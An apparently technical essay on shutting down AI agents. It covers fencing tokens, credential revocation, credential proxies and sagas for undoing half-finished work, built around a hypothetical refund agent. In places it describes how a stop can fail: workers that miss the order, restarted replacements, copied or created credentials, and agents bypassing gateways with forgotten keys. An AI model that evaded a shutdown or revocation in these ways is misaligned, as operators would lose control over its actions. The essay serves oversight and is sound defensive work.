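Suppose the operator has a complete list of the machines and orders each one to stop. The order might reach one machine in 20 milliseconds and another in 200, and the second would keep sending requests until the order arrived. Even if every machine stopped at exactly noon, messages sent just before noon would still be on their way.

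This also makes it hard to record what the workers were doing. Suppose a coordinating program hands refunds to a worker on another machine, and the operator copies each program's list of refunds. If the operator copies the coordinator's list just after refund 41 leaves and the worker's list just before it arrives, refund 41 appears in neither copy. If the operator copies the coordinator's list before the refund leaves and the worker's list after it arrives, it appears in both, and a restart from those copies could pay it twice.

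In 1985, Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, published a way to make a consistent record without stopping the system or using a shared clock. It relies on a *marker*, a special message that separates what a program sent before recording its state from what it sent afterwards. With one coordinator and one worker, it could go like this:

1. The coordinator records its own state: refunds 41 and 42 are waiting, and the worker has refund 40. It immediately sends the worker a marker.
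2. The coordinator carries on working and sends refund 41 behind the marker.
3. The worker, which has received neither message yet, finishes refund 40 and reports this to the coordinator.
4. The marker reaches the worker. The worker records that it has no refund in hand and sends a marker back. Refund 41 arrives a moment later, too late for the record.
5. The coordinator receives the report on refund 40 and then the worker's marker. Because the report came after the coordinator had recorded its state but before the marker, the coordinator adds it to the record as a message in transit.

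The combined record shows refunds 41 and 42 waiting, and refund 40 finished with its report on the way. Each refund appears exactly once. The system was never in this state, because refund 41 had left the coordinator before the worker finished refund 40. But it could have been if the messages had travelled at slightly different speeds, and the state is consistent with everything that happened before and after. With more programs, each one records its state when its first marker arrives and then sends markers to all the programs it communicates with.

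Chandy and Lamport designed the method partly to detect conditions that stay true once they become true, such as "the computation has finished". An operator could use it to confirm that a stop has worked. If the record shows no active worker, no waiting job and no message in transit, nothing is left to start more work. This holds only if the record includes every timer and supervisor, because an omitted supervisor could start a new worker later.

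The method also needs every link to deliver messages in the order they were sent and every program to take part. A payment provider won't pass on a shop's markers, so the shop can record which requests it has sent but has to ask the provider which ones went through.

### Refusing a worker that should have stopped

Pausing a worker can itself do damage. When several workers share data, a worker usually takes a *lock*, which gives it the sole right to change something. Locks generally expire, because otherwise a worker that crashed would keep its lock forever. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) shows how this can go wrong. A worker takes a lock, reads a file and prepares a change, but is paused before writing it. If the lock expires during the pause, a second worker can take the lock and change the file. The first worker then resumes as if it still held the lock and overwrites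 the newer version.

Kleppmann was writing about accidental pauses, but an operator who freezes an agent creates the same situation on purpose, often for much longer.

A *fencing token* prevents the overwrite. Each time the lock service grants the lock, it also gives out a number higher than the last one. The worker attaches the number to every request, and the service that receives the requests remembers the highest number $n$ it has seen. It accepts a request with number $t$ only if

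$$t \ge n$$

In an example from Hazelcast, which makes software for sharing data between computers, client 1 takes a lock and receives the number 1 as its token, then pauses for so long that it loses the lock. Client 2 takes the lock and contacts the storage service with a newer token, so the service rejects client 1's write when client 1 resumes. In a small demonstration from etcd's developers, whose database helps programs coordinate with each other, users pause one program, let a second take over, and see the first one's request fail when it resumes.

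A fencing token shows whether a worker is still the current one, unlike an idempotency key, which identifies an action. The receiving service has to check the token, because a paused worker can't detect that it is out of date. This also makes the token useful against a worker that the operator can't reach.

Under this rule, the service rejects an old worker's requests only after it has received a higher number. If no new worker contacts the service, it keeps accepting the old worker's requests, so an operator who wants to stop everything has to raise $n$ directly.

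### One stop, three workers

Suppose the refund agent has three workers that take refunds from a queue. The queue assigns each refund to one worker for a minute, then makes it available to another if the first hasn't finished. Each assignment comes with a fencing token. At ten o'clock the shop discovers that the agent is paying the wrong customers and orders it to stop.

Worker 1 receives the order and pauses. It has recorded a refund in the database but hasn't paid it.

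Worker 2 never receives the order to stop because its connection to the shop's control program has failed. It can still reach the queue and the payment provider, so it keeps issuing refunds at a rate of one every nine seconds, or about 33 more in five minutes.

An employee kills worker 3 just after it has sent a payment for a refund. The supervisor detects that the worker is gone and starts a replacement a few seconds later. The replacement finds the refund in the database with no confirmed payment, so it sends the payment again. Then it takes more refunds from the queue.

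A minute after the stop, worker 1's loan expires and the queue passes worker 1's refund to the replacement, which pays it too. If the shop resumes worker 1 at half past ten, worker 1 continues where it left off and tries to pay the same refund again.

| Worker | What the shop sees | What can go wrong | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paused | Pays a refund that another worker has already paid | Fencing token or idempotency key |
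| 2 | No reply | Keeps paying the wrong customers | A check outside the worker |
| 3 | Killed | Its replacement repeats a payment | Idempotency key |
| 3 | Killed | Its replacement takes new refunds | Turning off restarts, or a check outside the worker |

The idempotency keys have to come from the refund, not from the worker. If a replacement worker generates a new key, the provider will treat the repeated payment as a new one. Similarly, SoundGate recognises repeats only within a single run. Khan designed it this way so unrelated runs can use the same key without blocking each other. If the supervisor starts the replacement under a new run ID, SoundGate could release the same payment twice, and cancelling the old run would not stop the new one.

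Fencing tokens don't stop the replacement either, because it borrows refunds from the queue in the normal way and gets new, valid tokens. The tokens show only which worker should handle a refund, not whether any worker should.

A payment provider is also unlikely to check a shop's fencing tokens. The shop would do better to send all payments through a gateway of its own that checks them first. It could then stop the agent in this order:

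1. Stop the queue from lending refunds, so that no worker can get a new token.
2. Set the gateway's minimum above every number the queue has given out. No worker can now pay through it, including worker 2.
3. Turn off the supervisor's restarts, then stop the workers.
4. Check that no workers are running, and list the payments that the gateway forwarded but the provider hasn't confirmed.

Killing the workers first would trigger the supervisor and do nothing about worker 2. After the second step, the remaining steps are not urgent. The gateway works only if the workers can't bypass it, and a worker with a valid access token for the provider may be able to.

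### All the controls in one cockpit

A flight crew doesn't have to track down copies of a faulty system on other machines. The Ethiopian Airlines crew used the cutout switches without having to find out which computer was sending the commands or whether it would send more.

The switches worked as a gateway does, by closing the only route through which MCAS could move the stabiliser. Once the motor had power again, MCAS could act again, just as worker 2 would start paying again if the shop reopened its gateway before finding that worker.

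Here the crew is better off than most operators, because the aircraft's designers built the switches in. An operator has to build an equivalent before something goes wrong, and it will work only on actions that pass through systems the operator controls. If the agent has started other agents on other companies' computers, there may be no single switch that stops them all.

The operator is under less pressure after the stop than the Ethiopian pilots were. The pilots still had to pull hard on the column while they tried to work out what to do. Once the shop has closed its gateway, an employee can spend the afternoon looking for worker 2, and the worst likely outcome is that some customers wait longer for their money.

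## Cutting off access held outside the sandbox

An aircraft's controls are inside the aircraft, but an agent acts through accounts on other companies' computers, and its permission to use those accounts can remain valid after the agent is shut down. An operator who shuts down an agent therefore also has to cancel those permissions.

When the operating system kills a worker process, it doesn't notify the payment provider. Until the refund agent's access token expires, the provider will usually accept requests from any program that presents it. The killed worker can't use the token, but a restarted worker, a worker that never received the order to stop, or a thief may have a copy.

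*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes the signs that an operator might mistake for a complete stop. When a process exits, the operator knows only that one process has ended. When an issuer revokes a token, that token should stop working, but the agent may have used it to obtain others. Services may also have stored an earlier decision to grant the agent access, or already accepted work from it.

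### Passwords, keys and tokens

How long a permission survives depends partly on the type of credential.

| Credential | What it does | How long it usually works | Where copies may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Logs in to an account | Until someone changes it | Password managers, configuration files, the employee who lent it |
| Long-lived key | Identifies a program to a service | Months or years, often until someone deletes it | Configuration files, source code, backups |
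| Access token | Lets its holder make requests to a service | Minutes or hours | The runtime's memory, logs, other programs that the agent called |
| Refresh token | Obtains new access tokens | Days or weeks | The runtime's storage, backups |

In Microsoft's system, an access token lasts 60 to 90 minutes and a refresh token lasts 14 days or more, according to Microsoft Tech Community. A program uses the refresh token to get a new access token about once an hour. A thief who copies only the access token can use it for about an hour, but one who copies the refresh token may be able to keep renewing access for weeks.

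Agents can spread credentials in ways that ordinary programs don't. If a command prints a key in its output, the key becomes part of the conversation history. The runtime then sends it to the model's provider with every call, and may pass it to child agents. A snapshot of a virtual machine also contains any tokens that were in memory, so an operator who keeps the snapshot as evidence should protect it like a password.

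Some systems tie a token to one device, so a copy won't work on another. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) describes such a control in Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. This control wouldn't stop another program on the same machine from using the token.

### Revoking a token

Many services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account without knowing its password. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, defined how a program can cancel a token. Their standard, known as RFC 7009, works like this:

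1. The client, meaning the program that uses the token, sends the token to the issuer over an encrypted connection, along with its own credentials.
2. The issuer checks those credentials and confirms that it gave this token to this client. Otherwise it refuses the request.
3. The issuer invalidates the token. This should take effect immediately, but some of the issuer's servers may receive the change later than others.
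4. The issuer may also cancel related tokens. If the client sent a refresh token, the issuer should cancel the access tokens that came from the same permission, provided it supports that. If the client sent an access token, the issuer can choose whether to cancel the refresh token.
5. The issuer replies with code 200 for success. Code 503 means that the client must assume the token still exists, and may try again later.

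The shop should therefore send the refresh token, because cancelling only the access token might leave the agent able to get another. The standard also requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens.

The order of the stop also matters, because killing a worker that kept its tokens only in memory destroys the copy the shop needs for step 1. An administrator can usually still cancel the permission from the issuer's control panel, but has to find the right entry first.

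The success code can also be misleading. The issuer returns 200 even for a token it doesn't recognise, because an invalid token needs no cancelling. If an employee pastes in the wrong string, they see the same reply as if they had revoked the agent's token, but the agent's token still works.

### Why a service may accept a revoked token

An access token can be *self-contained*, meaning it carries its own permissions and expiry time. The issuer adds a digital signature, which only the issuer can produce but anyone can verify with the issuer's public key. When a request arrives, the service verifies the signature and compares the expiry time with its own clock. If both checks pass, it accepts the request without contacting the issuer.

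Revocation changes the issuer's records but not the signature or expiry time on a token already issued. A service that checks only those two things will therefore accept the token until it expires. Wong (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, reports that in Azure DevOps, the company's service for software developers, users could keep their access for up to an hour after an administrator disabled their account.

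Another approach uses a token that only refers to a record at the issuer. The service has to look up that record on every request, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. A third approach keeps the local check but makes tokens expire sooner. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) gives five minutes as an example lifetime. When the agent tries to renew a revoked permission, the issuer refuses.

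### The refund agent after the kill

Suppose the shop kills the refund agent at minute 0, when its access token has 60 minutes left. A program on another machine has a copy and keeps making refunds at the agent's full rate of 20 a minute. The number of refunds it can make is

$$N = r \times \min(L,\; t_r + t_p)$$

where $r$ is the rate, $L$ the time left on the token, $t_r$ the time the shop takes to revoke it and $t_p$ the time the revocation takes to reach the service. If the service checks only the expiry time, the revocation never reaches it and the copy works for the whole of $L$.

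The table applies when the shop also revokes the refresh token. In the last column, the other program has a copy of the refresh token too, and uses it to renew its access just before the shop revokes that token.

| How the service checks | Shop revokes at minute 0 | Shop revokes at minute 10 | Minute 10, refresh token copied too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry time only, 60-minute token | 1,200 | 1,200 | Up to 1,400 |
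| Asks the issuer on each request | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Expiry time only, 5-minute tokens | Up to 100 | Up to 100 | Up to 300 |

If the shop kills the agent but doesn't revoke the tokens, a copied refresh token that lasts 14 days would allow about 400,000 refunds, though the shop's account would presumably run out of money first.

Checking tokens with the issuer gives the best protection but adds a delay. If each check takes 50 milliseconds, the three steps of a refund take 0.15 seconds longer, which hardly matters when a refund takes nine seconds. The larger drawback is that if the issuer fails, the service must either refuse every request, including those from agents that are working properly, or accept tokens it can't check. A service can reuse the issuer's last answer for a short time, but then revocation is slower, as with the 35 seconds in OpenAI's Control Room.

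With five-minute tokens, the agent has to renew its access 12 times an hour, instead of once with a 60-minute token. If the issuer is down for ten minutes, an agent with five-minute tokens is certain to lose access for part of that time, while one with a 60-minute token has about a one-in-six chance of needing to renew during the outage. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* reports that the company tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and worse to use without removing the risk.

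That experience may not carry over to a refund agent, which can renew its tokens in the background and wait out a short failure. For payments, the shop would probably do best with a provider that checks every request. Five-minute tokens would be enough for the email service, because a few minutes of wrong messages would do less damage.

### Sending revocations to the services

*Continuous access evaluation* is meant to avoid this trade-off. The issuer notifies services when something important happens to an account, such as an administrator disabling it. Each service still checks tokens locally, but it also checks for notices about the account and can reject a token before it expires.

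Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns that a notice can take up to 15 minutes. In the refund example, a 15-minute delay would allow 300 more refunds after the shop revoked access. Because the system no longer relies on expiry to end access, Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours. Office 365 IT Pros cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. If a service missed the notice, a copy of a new 28-hour token could be used to make 33,600 refunds.

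Independent measurements are limited. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes tests by Fabian Bader, who timed revocation in 15 scenarios but ran only one series of measurements. Some events, such as deleting an account, also ended ordinary tokens early, so even without the new system, a token does not always last the full hour.

Both the service and the program using the token have to support the system. Microsoft started with its email, Teams and SharePoint services. The events it lists concern user accounts. The system does not cover guest accounts, so an agent using a guest account at a partner company could keep its access longer.

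A notice can also arrive without having any effect. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system with eight gateways, each with its own copy of an agent's permission. Two receivers each took in revocation notices and passed them to four of the gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the delivery looked successful to the issuer. But its four gateways let through all 112 calls they received, out of 225 in the whole system. That proportion results from how the researchers divided the calls among the gateways and doesn't show how often such faults happen.

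Liu and colleagues also ran an AI agent on ten tasks, twice each, and revoked its permission after its first tool call. When the gateways enforced the revocation, they denied all 31 of the agent's later calls. With the fault in place, the agent made 344 more calls and 145 changes to files and databases. The researchers conclude that an operator should treat a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and a separate check of the files and databases finds no further changes.

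### Shared logins and separate identities

Revoking access is harder when several programs use the same login. Kevin Bocek of CyberArk, which sells identity security, writes in SC Media's *An identity security crisis looms in the age of agentic AI* that groups of older office bots commonly share one employee's credentials. This makes it nearly impossible to tell which bot did what, or to contain a breach.

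Suppose the refund agent, a stock-ordering agent and the shop's manager all use the manager's login. Changing the password to stop the refund agent also locks out the stock agent and the manager, who needs the account to recover the wrong payments. Similarly, the 737 MAX pilots lost their own electric trim when they switched off the automatic trim. An employee may well delay the stop for fear of locking people out.

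If each agent has its own identity, the shop can revoke the refund agent's access without affecting anyone else's. With one identity per worker, the shop could cut off a single worker. The shop could also tell from the provider's records which refunds the agent made and which the manager made.

Standards for this are at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline a possible project at NIST, the US standards agency, to help companies distinguish agents from people and manage what each agent may do. They are considering existing standards such as SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and SCIM, which lets a company create, update and remove accounts across many systems.

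They also ask the public how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, so revocation was still an open question when they published the paper in February. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Jablonski, Müller and colleagues compared several proposals for agent identity and found that none met all five of their criteria. The main thing missing was a fast way to remove an agent's access and verify that it was gone.

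### Accounts the agent created

An agent with broad permissions can create new credentials. Suppose the refund agent makes a key in the shop's payment account so that another program can produce a nightly report. The key has no expiry date, and revoking the agent's own token may not disable it.

The shop can search the provider's records for everything the agent's identity created, which is another reason to give the agent its own identity. Denying the agent permission to create keys and accounts is safer still.

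This doesn't help if the agent has signed up for an outside service, such as a file-sharing site, with a password it chose. The shop may find out about the account only from the conversation history or a confirmation email, and would then have to reset the password or ask the site to close the account.

### Permissions at another company

The shop can also give part of its authority to an agent that somebody else runs. Suppose the refund agent asks a courier company's agent to arrange returns, and the courier's agent also arranges returns for other shops. When the shop withdraws its permission, the courier's agent might carry on with the shop's returns if left running, but shutting it down would interrupt its work for the other shops.

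*VERA* (2026), a proposal for revoking access across companies, recommends that a revocation name the single delegation the shop is withdrawing. An agent keeps working if it still has valid authority from elsewhere. Otherwise it loses its access, even if it belongs to another company.

Zhu and Wang add that the service that carries out an action has to enforce the withdrawal of permission. In a small set of tests without real outside providers, they tried to stop an action that an agent had already scheduled. The action still went through when they only cancelled the task, and when they withdrew the permission at its source. It failed only when the receiving service also blocked it.

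The shop can't install such a block at the courier, and the courier may offer no way to check what its agent is still doing. In that case, Zhu and Wang's protocol reports the result as "indeterminate" rather than treating silence or a timeout as a successful stop, and the shop would have to telephone the courier.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An operator can avoid much of this by never giving the agent the credentials. A *credential proxy* is a separate program that holds them and makes requests on the agent's behalf. For a refund, it could work like this:

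1. A worker asks the proxy to pay a customer $30. The request contains the worker's own identity but no credential for the payment provider.
2. The proxy checks that the worker still has permission to make refunds.
3. The proxy adds the provider's token and forwards the request.
4. The provider replies, and the proxy passes on the result without the token.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys research systems that do this. In one of them, SUDP, the user approves a precise description of an operation, and the program that holds the credentials carries out only a matching operation. An agent with approval for a $30 refund couldn't use it to issue a $300 refund.

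The shop's payment gateway could hold the provider's token in this way. A worker that never received the order to stop could not then bypass the gateway. The worker would still need a credential for the gateway, but the shop runs the gateway and can cancel that credential without waiting for another company. The gateway keeps its own access to the provider, so the manager can still look into the wrong payments through the gateway.

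The proxy has drawbacks. If it fails, every agent that depends on it loses access, and an attacker who breaks into it gets all the credentials at once. Like SoundGate, it controls only the requests that pass through it. Kelly acknowledges this limit in *AI Agent Kill Switches*, a post on the blog of Waxell, which sells such a gateway. An agent that has found a forgotten key in a configuration file can use it to access the service directly.

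Kelly also points out that operators rarely use a kill switch, so it can break without anyone noticing. For example, a change to the login system might make every revocation request fail. Short-lived tokens have an advantage because the agent has to renew them all day, so a fault in renewal shows up quickly.

Lu would have an independent program confirm after a shutdown that the agent's permissions are gone. The shop can do a simple version by hand if it has kept a secure copy of the old token. An employee uses the token to make a harmless request to each service, such as looking up a balance, and checks that the service refuses it. If the payment provider still accepts the token, the shop can ask it to block the agent's account instead of waiting an hour for the token to expire.

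## Dealing with half-finished work

Once an agent has stopped and lost its access, its operator still has to deal with its half-finished work. Cancelling the refund agent's token blocks new payments but doesn't finish a refund that a worker had already begun. Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop requires closing each of these in turn.

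A half-finished job can be worse than one the agent completed or never began. If an agent stops after recording a refund but before paying it, the shop's database shows a refund, so nobody checks whether the money was sent. The customer has neither the goods nor the money. If the agent had never started, the request would still be in the queue, where somebody would eventually deal with it.

*Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* describes a similar problem in a service that books a trip through several companies. If the service fails partway, the traveller may have a flight but no hotel, and trying again may book a second flight.

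### Which actions the operator can undo

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents in business use, sorts actions by whether the operator can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all. A slightly different division is more useful for repairs. An action is *reversible* if the operator can restore the earlier condition exactly. It is *open to compensation* if a later action can offset its effects, although the original action stays on record. It is *irreversible* if no later action can offset much of its effect.

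| Action | Class | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a product description | Reversible | Restore the old text |
| Recording a refund that nobody has paid yet | Reversible | Cancel the entry |
| Paying the wrong customer | Open to compensation | Ask for the money back, perhaps in vain |
| Booking a courier | Open to compensation | Cancel, perhaps for a fee |
| Sending an email | Irreversible | Send a correction |
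| Deleting a file that has no backup | Irreversible | Nothing |

An action's class can change while the agent is stopped. A hotel may allow free cancellation until six in the evening and charge for one night if the booking is cancelled later. A wrong price on the shop's website is easy to reverse until a customer buys at that price. An operator who has paused an agent therefore can't always finish investigating before making repairs.

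The proposed design requires explicit permission for any action that nobody can compensate for, which works only if someone has classified every tool correctly. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) presents a program that logs an agent's actions and runs the compensating actions itself. If the program can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. Its developers worried that raising an error each time would interfere with normal work, such as printing, which no tool can reverse.

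That assumption is harmless for a tool that looks up a balance, but an email tool also has no compensating action. An operator whose agent handles money would be safer treating unknown tools as irreversible, even though staff would have to approve more actions.

### Why a transaction can't cover the whole refund

A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. To move $30 between two accounts, a program opens a transaction, subtracts $30 from one balance, adds $30 to the other, and then *commits*, which makes both changes permanent. If the program stops running before it commits, the database discards both changes.

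If a refund consisted only of database entries, killing the agent at any moment would leave either a whole refund or none. But the payment and the email happen on other companies' computers, where the shop's database can't undo them.

Programmers can use two-phase commit to run one transaction across several systems. A coordinating program first sends each system a request to prepare its change and confirm that the change can be completed. If every system confirms, the coordinator sends a second message to commit. Between the two messages, each system has to keep the affected records locked because the transaction could still be committed or cancelled. If the coordinator freezes at that point, the systems may have to wait until it recovers.

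Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* warns that obtaining a shared lock across systems takes a lot of resources, and can be impossible when the network between them fails. The Main Thread's *The Saga Pattern* criticizes two-phase commit for treating a network of services as one big database. A payment provider also has little reason to let a shop lock its records, and an email service can't leave a message half sent.

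### Sagas

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses database jobs that run so long that they hold up shorter ones. It proposes replacing the single large transaction with a *saga*, a sequence of smaller transactions that each commit separately. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions run to amend the part that did.

If the steps are $T_1$ to $T_n$ and $C_i$ is the compensating action for step $T_i$, a saga ends in one of two ways:

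$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \dots, T_j,\; C_j, \dots, C_1$$

Here $j$ is the number of steps that finished before the failure. The compensations run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If a worker stops after refunding a customer, the shop can work backwards by recovering the money and then cancelling the database entry. It can also work forwards by sending the missing email, which is better if the customer was entitled to the refund.

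Unlike a single transaction, a saga exposes its intermediate steps to other programs. For the few seconds between recording a refund and paying it, the customer's account page may show a refund that hasn't arrived. If the shop freezes the agent between those steps overnight, the page may show it until morning. Other agents may also act on these steps. If the stock-ordering agent has already counted a pair of returned shoes and ordered fewer new ones, cancelling the refund may leave the shop short. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* warns that compensating for one agent's work may require coordination with others.

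*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a compensation can also fail. For example, a customer who has spent the money may not be able to return it.

A halted agent can't run its own compensations, so another program or a person has to. *Robust Agent Compensation* gives a further reason not to leave this job to the model: the model's success at cleaning up depends heavily on the problem, the type of disruption and the prompt. Whoever does the repairs also needs separate credentials. Otherwise, cancelling the agent's access would cut off theirs too, leaving them like the Ethiopian Airlines pilots, who had no power to correct the trim.

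Few research systems help with any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works (about 6 per cent) included a way to roll back changes. The survey covered research works, so the figure doesn't show how well commercial products handle rollback.

### Three refunds caught partway

At ten o'clock the shop kills the refund agent. Each of the three workers is partway through a $30 refund:

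- **Ana:** the worker has recorded her refund but not sent the payment.
- **Ben:** the worker has paid him and received confirmation, but hasn't emailed him.
- **Chloe:** the worker has sent the payment request to the provider and received no reply.

In the shop's database, all three may look the same, with only a refund on record. The provider's records will show Ben's payment. If they show no payment for Chloe, her request may have been lost, or the provider may still be processing it.

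The repair depends on whether the refund was right, because the shop may have stopped the agent for paying the wrong people.

| Customer | If the refund is right | If the refund is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Pay her, then email her | Cancel the database entry |
| Ben | Email him | Ask for the money back and correct the entry |
| Chloe | Resend the payment with the same idempotency key, then email her | Wait for the provider's final answer, then treat her like Ana or Ben |

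### How the idempotency key settles Chloe's refund

Chloe's payment request included an idempotency key, such as "refund-1003". If her refund is right, an employee resends the request with the same key and amount.

1. If the provider never received the first request, it pays Chloe now.
2. If it has already paid her, it recognises the key and returns the earlier result without paying again.
3. If it is still processing the first request, it typically reports this, and the employee tries again later.

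Chloe receives $30 exactly once in every case, and the employee never has to find out what happened to the first request. Checking the provider's records and then paying with a new key would be riskier. The check might find nothing because the first request was still on its way, and the provider would then make both payments.

The same procedure works for Ana. The provider hasn't seen her key before, so it pays her. The employee doesn't need to know which of the two had a request in flight, and this would save a lot of work if the agent were paying 300 workers instead of three. If the shop resent 100 uncertain payments with new keys and half of the originals had gone through, it would overpay by $1,500.

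But the key must still be available after the kill. The worker can recompute a key derived from the refund's number, but it has to save a random key in the database before sending the payment. Providers also tend to keep keys for a limited time, often about a day, so a shop that freezes its agent on Friday and resends the payment on Monday could pay Chloe twice.

If Chloe's refund was wrong, the employee shouldn't resend the request, because the provider would make the payment if the first request had been lost. An idempotency key prevents a second payment but can't cancel the first.

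### The order of repairs

Once the shop is sure that no worker can act, an employee could make the repairs in this order:

1. Check the original requests to see which refunds were right.
2. Resend the correct payments to Ana and Chloe with their keys. If a payment was wrong, get the provider's final answer and ask for any money back.
3. Correct the database to match the provider's records.
4. Send the emails.

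The payments come first because the keys expire and money gets harder to recover. Nobody can take back an email, so the emails come last. If the shop told Ana that her money was on its way and the payment then failed, it would have to write to her again. Ben already has his money, so he can wait a few hours for confirmation.

The employee shouldn't leave this to the agent, which may repeat finished steps when it resumes. Removing the last few messages from its conversation history doesn't help either because, as *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains, that doesn't undo file changes or requests already sent. It could even remove the agent's record of having paid Ben.

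### Holding actions back before they take effect

An action is easiest to undo before it leaves the system. An *outbox* is a list of outgoing actions that a separate program releases later. For example, the worker puts an email in the outbox, and the program sends it once the provider has confirmed the payment. After a halt, the operator also stops that program and deletes anything that shouldn't go out.

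*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research in which holding an agent's external actions for checking reduced irreversible mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes one such system, Cordon, which keeps an agent's changes separate and checks them before releasing any. Another system sends actions through an outbox that doesn't send the same action twice.

The refund agent could hold payments this way as well as emails. In the earlier example, it made about 172 wrong payments over about eight and a half minutes. With a ten-minute outbox, all of them would still have been waiting when the agent stopped, and the shop could have deleted them. Customers would hardly notice a ten-minute delay in a refund. An outbox is less useful for an agent that needs each result before it can choose its next action.

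### How a process plant shuts down

The closest engineering precedent for stopping such an agent is shutting down a process plant. Perez explains that a refinery or reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or mid-reaction, so an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. Operators of a heat-producing reactor might first stop the supply of raw material, then keep cooling and stirring until the contents have reacted, then lower the pressure, and only then turn off the pumps. Cutting all the power at the start would stop the cooling but not the reaction.

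The refund agent's operator can follow a similar order by blocking new refunds first and then settling those in progress. The shop's own access to the payment provider corresponds to the cooling, because staff need it until they have settled the last refund.

According to Perez, a plant's protective layers include an operator's response to an alarm, an automatic shutdown, relief valves and physical containment. The automatic shutdown has its own sensors, logic and valves, and brings the plant to a safe state that engineers have defined in advance. In a common arrangement, loss of power or signal also brings the plant to that state. An agent's operator would have to define a safe state for each kind of task, which is harder because an agent may leave different actions unfinished each time.

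The law also provides for orderly shutdowns. US rules assign emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators". When a federal court halts dangerous work, the law still provides for people to stop it "in a safe and orderly manner". After a refinery fire at Richmond in 2012, California required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. A shop could let any employee pause the agent but leave the repairs to people who know how to do them.

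The software that performs a shutdown can become a target. In 2017, investigators found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it had shut the plant down by accident. A program that can reverse a shop's payments would also attract thieves, so the shop should not give the agent access to it.

### Whether the refund agent stops "in a safe state"

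Under paragraph 4(e) of the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system must be provided to its user in a form that lets the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", halt it in a safe state. The EU's AI Act does not define "safe state".

The wording of this requirement describes only the system, so on a narrow reading the refund agent meets it as soon as its workers have paused and saved their histories. A wider reading of "safe state" also includes the condition of whatever the system was changing, such as Ana's unpaid refund.

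Under the same article, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A $30 refund that arrives a day late hardly threatens any of these, so the refund agent would probably pass on the wider reading too. An agent that had closed one water main and stopped before opening another would pass only on the narrow reading. The wider reading fits the article's purpose better. The wording also seems to allow an orderly stop that takes a little time, since it refers to a procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt".

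The duty probably doesn't apply to the refund agent. INNOQ's *Annex III*, an unofficial guide to the Act's list of high-risk uses, names eight areas, including biometrics, employment and law enforcement, but not customer refunds. The list does cover AI safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page. A badly timed halt in those systems could do much more harm.

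Even for those systems, the duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but the EU postponed it that July. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices from 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use on those dates will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private electricity company that installs an agent in November 2027 and does not change its design might therefore never have to provide such a stop. It is unclear whether replacing the agent's model would count as a significant change.

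### Knight Capital's unwanted shares

Some agents, if stopped mid-task, would leave a problem that gets worse while the operator investigates. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market on 1 August 2012. The software was conventional, but an AI agent that trades could leave the same kind of problem.

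Knight had installed new code on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still contained code for a function Knight had stopped using years before, and customer orders of a new type switched that function on again. The old code had once counted the shares traded so that it could stop when an order was complete. Knight had since moved the counting elsewhere in the software without retesting the function, so the server kept trading on customer orders that were already complete.

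The system made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

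Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not linked it to anything that could stop the orders. At their average rate of growth, Knight's positions would have passed that limit in about a second.

When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it hadn't meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning it didn't own them and would have to buy them later. It would lose money if the first group fell in price or the second group rose.

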